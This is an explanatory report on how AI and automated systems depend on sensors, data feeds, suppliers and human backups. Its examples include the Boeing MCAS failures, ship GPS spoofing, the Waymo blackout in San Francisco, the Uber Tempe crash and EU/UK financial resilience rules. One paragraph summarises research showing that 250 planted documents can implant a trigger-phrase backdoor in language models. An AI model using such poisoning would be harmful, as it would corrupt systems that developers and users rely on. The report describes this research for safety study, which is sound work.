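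The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, distinguishes two ways a vane sensor on an aircraft can fail. If a wire breaks, the aircraft's computer detects the fault and stops labelling the data as valid. If a bird bends the vane or a workshop calibrates it badly, the computer keeps sending wrong values labelled as valid.

Lion Air flight 610 had the second kind of fault:

1. A repair shop miscalibrated a sensor, and its checks didn't reveal the mistake.
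2. On 28 October 2018, mechanics fitted the sensor to the left side of the aircraft. Its readings differed from those of the right-hand sensor by 21 degrees.
3. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely.
4. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor. Once the flaps were up, MCAS reacted to the false reading by moving the stabiliser, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.
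5. The pilots used a switch on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. It did so more than twenty times in about six and a half minutes.
6. Eventually the stabiliser had moved so far that the pilots couldn't hold the nose up by pulling on the column. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

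Boeing had designed a warning for when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which this aircraft didn't have.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Investigators still disagree about why its sensor failed. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), concluded that an object, most likely a bird, hit the sensor's vane and broke it off, while Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault. Both agree about the role of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, which would have reacted to a false high reading whatever its cause.

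The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. The threshold has to be that wide because air flows differently past the two sides of the aircraft. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column alone.

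If the computer detects that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other, so it again depends on a single sensor. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS could push the nose down only once.

### How many sensors does a vote need?

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, which can switch off when its sensors disagree because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that must keep running needs at least three sensors, so that it can use the middle reading, which one faulty sensor can't move far from the true value. More generally, a system needs 2f + 1 sensors to outvote f faulty ones, provided that every computer receives the same readings.

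Majority voting among redundant computers can fail when they receive different values from the same source. A weak electrical signal halfway between 0 and 1 may register as 0 in one computer and 1 in another. A faulty computer can also send conflicting votes. Suppose that computers A, B and C vote on whether a car should brake. A's sensors indicate that it should, B's sensors indicate that it shouldn't, and C is faulty. C sends "brake" to A and "don't brake" to B, so A and B each count a two-to-one majority for their own vote and issue opposite commands. Having A and B tell each other how C voted doesn't solve the problem. If A reports that C voted to brake, B can't determine whether C sent two different votes or A misreported C's vote.

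If a faulty computer, C, sends different votes to A and B, adding a fourth computer, D, lets them agree on one. A, B and D send each other the vote they received from C, and each takes the majority of the three versions, so all three have the same vote for C. If D is the faulty one instead, A and B each have two correct copies of C's vote, which outvote D's. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that tolerating f faults of this kind takes at least 3f + 1 computers, which means four for one fault and seven for two. Digital signatures reduce the number, because a computer then can't alter a vote it passes on.

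Adding more sensors doesn't protect against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables them all. Suppose each of a car's three cameras misses an obstacle one time in 1,000. If the misses are independent, two or more cameras will miss the same obstacle about three times in a million. But if thick fog blinds all three for 0.1% of the driving time, they will all miss about one obstacle in 1,000, more than 300 times as many.

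Majority voting among redundant sensors can reject the only correct reading. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two matching readings and rejected the third, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent.

Mixing sensor types helps because radar works in fog that blinds cameras. However, if a car has two cameras and one radar, a simple majority vote still favours the cameras. The software has to weight each sensor according to the conditions, so it also has to detect the fog.

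### Satellite navigation

RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* explains that jamming drowns satellite navigation signals in noise, so a receiver can't work out its position, while spoofing feeds it false signals that produce a wrong but believable position. Three receivers on the same ship would all be spoofed together, so comparing their positions wouldn't reveal the error.

GPS interference is now common in some waters. In the first quarter of 2025, it affected more than 180 vessels in the Red Sea area, according to gCaptain, and the average jump in false positions was 6,300 kilometres, up from 600 in the previous quarter. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May 2025. A ship-tracking company blamed GPS interference, though that isn't an official finding.

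On 17 June 2025, the tanker Front Eagle, carrying about two million barrels of oil, collided with the tanker Adalynn, which caught fire. The RNT Foundation (2025), which campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, lists the collision among accidents that show the impact of interference with its signals. The United Arab Emirates initially attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Both explanations could be partly right, since a crew that receives false position data is more likely to misjudge.

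False positions also mislead people and systems far from the ship, because ships broadcast their positions to each other and to tracking services. In March 2026, spoofing made stationary vessels appear to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, according to MGN's *GPS Spoofing Disrupts Ship Traffic Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An AI system that predicted oil deliveries from ship movements would have counted stationary tankers as on their way.

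### Maps, feeds and documents

Other live data have similar weaknesses. A driverless car's map may include a lane that road workers closed last night, so the car has to be able to rely on its cameras when they conflict with the map.

AI weather forecasting depends heavily on one supplier, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Two rival models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, were both trained on the centre's reconstruction of past weather. Both can also start their forecasts from the centre's estimate of current conditions, in which case a mistake in that estimate would affect both.

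An AI system can lose access to web search for commercial reasons. In August 2025, Microsoft shut down the service that let other companies' programs search Bing, and steered customers towards a product on its own AI platform. Chatbot makers that relied on the old service had about three months' notice.

Many companies also connect a model to their internal documents. The software finds the passages closest in meaning to a question and adds them to the model's input. Closeness in meaning doesn't depend on a document's age, so last year's version of a policy can rank above the current one.

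According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for millions of customers for six hours. Amazon says that in one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It hasn't said which incident, so the six-hour outage may have been unrelated to the wiki.

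Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages.

Even on Amazon's account, "unrelated" seems too strong. The incident depended on an old page, a tool that passed on its contents as good advice, an engineer who trusted the tool, and a system that let one mistake do wide damage. Fixing any of the four would probably have prevented or limited the outage.

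### Training data as a supply

Training data also come from a few suppliers. The largest is Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has copied billions of web pages and gives the copies away. It provided 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A 2024 Mozilla study found that at least 30 of 47 language models had used it. Wikipedia, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and collections of books and scientific papers supply much of the rest.

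Websites have been restricting crawlers, the programs that collect this text. Sites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to request that crawlers stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined 14,000 websites behind C4, a widely used dataset taken from Common Crawl. It found that robots.txt files had put about 5% of C4's text off limits within a year, and 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

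Blocking AI crawlers has become easier to enforce. Cloudflare, which sits in front of about a fifth of all websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, and began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access. Some publishers sell access directly, and Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. A licence makes the supply of data more dependable while it lasts, but the supplier can raise the price or decline to renew.

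A block on crawlers doesn't cause an outage, because AI companies keep the text they have already collected. They do lose new text, so their models gradually know less about recent events. The remaining data also become less representative if reputable news sites block crawlers and spam sites don't. Crawler operators can count the pages they failed to collect, but the effect on the model is much harder to measure.

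Even a small amount of wrong training data can do harm. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is a mild fault, and the researchers didn't show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. Losing 250 documents from a training set of millions would make no noticeable difference.

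### What the usual checks miss

A freshness check rejects data older than a set limit. It would catch a frozen price feed, and the Marco Polo probably would not have run aground if its chart had stopped showing an estimated position after 15 minutes without a satellite fix. But the check would have missed the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, which sent new readings the whole time, all of them wrong. The date a document was last edited is also an unreliable guide, because an old safety manual may still be correct, and a page that has been out of date for years may have had a typo fixed yesterday. The clock used to measure the data's age can be wrong too. The Admiralty (2025), which publishes Britain's nautical charts, warns that spoofing can make a system report the correct position with the wrong time.

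Software can catch larger errors by setting limits on plausible values. A ship travelling at 17 knots covers about 500 metres a minute, so it can safely reject a jump of 6,300 kilometres. These limits miss a false position that moves away from the true one at a believable speed. The Marco Polo's estimated positions would have passed any such test, because the system had calculated them from the ship's speed and heading.

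Tight limits on what data a system accepts cause the opposite mistake, rejecting correct data. gCaptain reports that when a ship came close to Bond Reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef, a traffic operator ashore dismissed an unusual grounding alert as an error, so the crew got no timely warning. Data from rare emergencies look a lot like faulty data, so a filter that discards everything unusual will discard them too.

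A safe default is what a system does after rejecting its data. The new MCAS switches off, a shop can hide a price it can't confirm, and a chatbot can tell the user that its search failed. This works only if another check has noticed the problem and the default suits the situation. Dead reckoning is a sensible default for a few minutes in open water, but not for three hours in fog on the way to a harbour.

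## Are human operators a backup or a bottleneck?

Human operators are a backup when they take over from failed automation, like the London data centre staff who connected the standby power supply by hand. They are a critical dependency when the automation needs their approval to continue, and they become a bottleneck when many machines need approval at once. Both arrangements can work well for years, because normal operation rarely tests them.

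### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software can request advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

Most of these requests are soft dependencies. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), which was investigating the industry, Waymo wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone replies. Dark traffic lights were an exception. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer, which made the assistants a hard dependency.

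On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's filing to a state regulator (Waymo, 2026), some traffic signals were out from noon, and its cars crossed the affected junctions for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., around sunset, requests for human assistance began to far exceed the usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an assistant answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

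Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to collect the car. Some accounts misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings involved no long wait.

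The cars that did wait caused serious problems. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), by the city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline also depended on human staff, and the blackout overloaded it along with the remote assistants.

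Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. A remote assistant could approve a car to move while other cars still block it.

### How the queue grows

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a well-staffed service can fall behind. A company's 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and 25 assistants handle the requests, which take one minute each. About 17 requests arrive each minute, so the assistants are busy 67% of the time. By the standard formula for queues with random arrivals, only about 4% of requests have to wait, and those wait seven seconds on average, so the company would see little reason to hire more people.

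Then a blackout raises the rate to six requests per car per hour. Now 100 arrive each minute and the assistants answer 25. If that continued, 750 requests would be waiting after ten minutes. The real number would be lower, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. If W cars are stuck, W changes each minute by:

(1,000 − W) × 6/60 − 25 = 75 − 0.1W

About 475 cars are stuck after ten minutes, and the number levels off near 750, when the 250 cars still moving send just enough requests to keep the assistants busy. Each stuck car waits about half an hour for an answer that takes one minute to give. Even if the request rate then returned to normal, the assistants would need about 50 minutes to clear the queue.

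| Assistants | Requests per car per hour | Cars stuck once the queue levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 750 |
| 50 | 6 | 500 |
| 75 | 6 | 250 |
| 25 | 2 | 250 |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stuck. Cutting requests by two-thirds helps as much as tripling the staff, and it costs far less if the cars can drive safely without the answers.

Waymo's remote assistance did have redundancy. It has four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one fails, its work moves to the others. This protects against losing a site but not against a surge in requests, which leaves every site short of staff at once. Waymo's cars can also pull over by themselves if they lose contact with the assistants. In San Francisco, the cars apparently still had a connection and were waiting for a late answer, so this fallback didn't apply.

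Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for a real fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross dark signals with less help. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

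Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. The timeline supports this. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests, because its own facilities had lost power. In the invented example, suspending the service ten minutes into the surge would have left 475 cars stuck instead of 750, and suspending it beforehand would have avoided the queue. At 3 p.m. Waymo knew the power cut was large, though not that a surge was coming.

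California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state adopted in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff, but the state's summary mentions no minimum number on duty, and an order to leave won't help much if a car is still waiting for a remote assistant.

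Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports two stricter proposals. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to US road safety regulators, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut phone networks and block roads as well as knock out traffic signals.

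Waymo's blackout fix also covers only one kind of emergency. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Days later, it recalled its robotaxis over how they handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police had also directed traffic during the blackout. These weren't necessarily failures of remote assistance, but each new kind of problem could cause another surge of requests for it.

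### The last safeguard in Tempe

In 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the only operator, who was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

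| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, who is pushing a bicycle across the road, but never classifies her correctly |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system doesn't apply full braking because it can no longer avoid the crash |
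| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control if the danger was real. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 66 feet per second, so an operator who first noticed the danger when the delay began would have had less than 80 feet to react.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse. However, a test track experiment in Britain also found that the standard car could avoid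 the collision or slow down considerably.

Because both kinds of automatic braking were unavailable, the operator was a single point of failure. The operator's phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight. The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber couldn't document how often anyone checked the footage.

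The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Repeating a route that often without incident makes a person more familiar with the road but less likely to expect trouble.

### Why people are poor at watching machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft decades before driverless cars. Automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with the parts engineers couldn't automate, including rare emergencies. It also takes away the daily practice that prepared people for those emergencies.

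Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it works faster and uses more information than they can.

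Taking over requires knowing what the process is doing, and this takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two to understand the situation. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the person needs to be more skilled than usual.

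Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully. This conflicts with the usual advice for computer services, where graceful degradation keeps users happy. The two aims are compatible if the system keeps working at a reduced level and also raises an alarm. For example, a chatbot that switches to a weaker backup model can keep answering while alerting the engineers.

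### Do unused skills fade?

Bainbridge warned that former manual operators were "riding on their skills" and that their successors would never acquire those skills. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

Four Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without it. A study of 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, compared their unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely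 to explain it.

But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics noted that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose much skill.

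Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection, so the clinics' patients or working conditions may have changed. Relying on the AI may also have made doctors less attentive even when it was on. The study is a good reason to track doctors' unaided results, but it doesn't establish how much skill they lost or how quickly.

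Skill loss would matter most during an outage. Suppose a clinic's AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, and skill loss means its doctors find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred when they work without it. The clinic would then miss adenomas in about six more patients per 10,000. The same skill loss would be much more serious if the AI failed for a month, or if a doctor moved to a clinic without AI.

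### When companies cut the backup staff

Removing operators also removes their skills. Uber's test cars originally carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system and record events. Uber removed the second operator in late 2017, a few months before the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and reduced safety redundancy. A second person might not have seen the pedestrian, but would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television unnoticed. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

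Office work has similar cases. In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. Klarna, a payments company that said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, resumed recruiting people for customer service in 2025. Both companies reversed course because of everyday service problems rather than AI outages.

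An outage would reveal the staff shortage much faster. Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer questions an hour. An AI answers 800, and twenty staff answer the other 200, at ten an hour each. If the model provider goes offline for three hours, about as long as Claude had errors on 3 September 2026, 2,400 questions go unanswered. Before it adopted the AI, the company would have needed 100 staff, who could have answered all the questions themselves.

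Keeping 80 extra people in case of a three-hour outage would be far too expensive. The company can accept the backlog if the questions are about delivery dates, since the AI can answer most of them when it returns. Callers to a hospital's appointment line or a bank's fraud line can't wait that long. The company should decide which questions staff must be able to answer during an outage, and keep enough people who know how.

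### Drills, spare staff and safe defaults

Drills address the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. Training should teach general strategies, because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Clinics could schedule some examinations without AI, although this would harm any patients whose doctors find less as a result.

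Training alone leaves some uncertainty about whether a backup will work in real use. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, so, like a backup connection that a company tests once a year, it might have an undiscovered fault.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's argument to remedies such as training and procedures, which can make a problem worse. In an example from Bainbridge, companies train operators to follow written instructions, then rely on them to improvise when the instructions don't cover the emergency.

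Staffing for the worst hour is simple but wasteful. In the taxi example, the company would need about 100 assistants instead of 25 to keep up during the blackout, and on normal days they would be busy only 17% of the time. On-call staff would be cheaper. If 75 trained people logged in ten minutes after the surge began, the queue would reach about 475 cars and clear about 15 minutes later. That works only if they are free and have power and internet at home, so some should live outside the city.

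The most dependable remedy is a safe default that doesn't require a human to act. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and inexpensive. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, because no person can act in time. If engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process at all. By that standard, Uber should have kept some form of emergency braking during its tests, even if it caused some unnecessary stops. Uber later made Volvo's system available alongside its own.

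Robotaxis need a default action for when a remote operator is slow to answer, as well as for when the connection is lost. A car that has waited a minute at a junction where the traffic lights are out could treat it as a four-way stop and cross, or drive to the kerb. Crossing without confirmation is a form of failing open, and carries some risk if the software has misjudged the junction. But human guidance can also be wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. For some decisions, such as letting an AI agent send a large payment, waiting for a person may be the right default, because the approval is there to limit what the AI can do alone.

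## Who must identify these dependencies, and by what method?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, banks, insurers and most other financial firms must by law identify the outside suppliers their services rely on. An EU directive, NIS2, sets broader duties on supplier risk for larger companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Many other organisations that use AI decide for themselves whether to do this. The usual method is to list the dependencies, rate them, decide how long each service can be down, plan how to leave each important supplier, and test the plans by switching things off.

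### Listing and rating the dependencies

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) adapts this method to AI. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that most AI regulation concerns whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, and that a system can meet all three standards even if the firm using it has no way to work without it. Different teams usually handle the system's quality and the firm's dependence on it, so a bank may check a model for bias without recording which services would stop if the model went offline.

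The firm starts its list with the services that customers rely on, such as payments. For each service, it records every AI component involved, including those inside purchased software. It then rates each component on two scales, criticality and substitutability. Criticality, which is high or low, measures how badly the service would suffer without the component. On the second scale, a component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model in reasonable time, degradable if the service could fall back on something simpler, such as fixed rules or manual work, and irreducible if neither is possible. The combinations give four tiers.

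| Tier | Criticality | Substitute | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Inform the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler method | Decide how long the service can run on the substitute, and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | None | Make sure no important service starts to rely on it |
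| 4 | Low | Easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring |

The tier depends on the firm as much as on the model. Two banks can use the same model and put it in different tiers because only one of them kept its old system.

Shelby concedes that the ratings depend on judgement and suggests replacing them with a score for the time and effort a substitution would take. The paper applies the scheme only to invented examples, so there is no evidence yet that firms using it have fewer or shorter outages.

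### A bank that screens payments with one outside model

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitored its payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has also scrapped the rules, the model is in Tier 1.

Suppose a bank kept its old rules, which puts its model in Tier 2. (The figures here are invented.) The bank sends each of its 20,000 payments an hour to another company's model, which flags 40 as possible fraud. A reviewer needs six minutes to check a flagged payment, and the bank has ten reviewers on duty, so they have plenty of time. The old rules are cruder and flag 400 payments an hour.

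The bank decides that no payment should wait more than two hours. When the model goes down, the rules flag 400 payments an hour and the reviewers clear 100, so the queue grows by 300 an hour. A payment flagged t hours into the outage waits 300t / 100 = 3t hours, so payments flagged after the first 40 minutes wait more than two hours. Claude's errors on 3 September 2026 lasted nearly three hours, much longer than that.

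Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". This bank would need 40 reviewers to keep up. It could instead have the rules flag only payments above a threshold, set so that about 100 an hour need review, and let the smaller ones through. That accepts some fraud in return for paying people on time, and the bank should decide whether to do it before an outage.

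A time limit doesn't help if the model keeps answering but gets worse, so Shelby also recommends deciding in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. The bank could test the model every hour with 200 known frauds. A model that normally catches 90% of them would catch about 180, give or take a few. If the bank switches to its rules whenever the number falls below 170, it will switch by mistake about once every four days. With a threshold of 160, it would almost never switch by mistake, and a real fall to 75% would trigger the switch in about 94% of tests, but a fall to 85% would trigger it in only 2%. The bank also has to keep the test frauds up to date, because criminals change their methods.

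Shelby's last step is to rate each supplier as a whole. Suppose the same company's model also runs the bank's customer service chatbot, and the chatbot's backup is the bank's call centre. If the bank planned to borrow call centre staff to review payments, an outage at the supplier would leave it needing the same people for both jobs. The bank wouldn't see this conflict by checking each plan separately.

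### Exit plans and deliberate failures

A fallback covers an outage of hours, while an exit plan covers losing a supplier for months or permanently. The plan should name a replacement, the data the firm must recover, the person who can decide to leave, and how long the move will take. It shouldn't assume the supplier will give notice, as the government order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between the firm's programs and the model so engineers can change suppliers in one place.

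The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, surveyed the industry in 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), firms described many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

The payments bank could test its fallback in stages:

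1. Run the old rules alongside the model on live payments, without acting on them, and compare the results.
2. Let the rules handle 1% of payments.
3. Block the connection to the model for an hour, with engineers ready to restore it.
4. Repeat the test on a busy day, for longer than the two-hour limit.

The last stage matters because a quiet hour would probably hide the shortage of reviewers. With a tenth of the usual payments, the rules would flag only 40, and the ten reviewers would cope easily.

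Netflix popularized testing by deliberate failure in 2011, when it described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours. A bank can apply the same principle but has to be more careful, since a failed test could delay someone's wages. These tests also reveal dependencies that nobody listed. For example, if the old rules a bank keeps as a backup for its AI model turn out to use the model supplier's login service, the bank learns this while engineers are standing by.

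Staff should also be able to tell when a backup is running. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a hospital chatbot that silently switches to a general model when its medical one is unavailable. They suggest the hospital could forbid this and have the chatbot tell doctors which model they are using.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but doesn't make redundancy compulsory. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In July, Shelby noted that the deal still needed formal adoption.

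Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the payments model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection. It would apply if the bank used the same outside model to rank job applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company that builds such a system is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, even if the model's maker doesn't give it the information it needs.

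The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, demands much more. It treats an AI model like any other technology behind a financial service. All but the smallest firms, which face lighter rules, must keep spare technology capacity and test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. They must also keep a register of their technology contracts and have exit plans for suppliers of critical functions. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the contracts must cover continuity, the return of data, termination and subcontracting.

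EU supervisors use these registers to find suppliers that matter to the whole sector. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) considered how many firms relied on each supplier for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* names the companies, which include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the data centre company Equinix, Deutsche Telekom and Bloomberg. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If serious problems persist, national regulators can make banks stop using the service.

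UK rules closely follow the method in this section. Financial firms must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each service can tolerate, map what each one depends on, and show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The Treasury can also designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, which are the same four cloud companies. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

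Neither list includes a company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the EU oversight, said in December 2026 that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Some suppliers of AI models, such as Google and Amazon, are on both lists because they are also cloud companies. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has a designated supplier, but a bank that buys the same model from Anthropic doesn't. Even for Google and Amazon, the UK oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, which may not include AI models.

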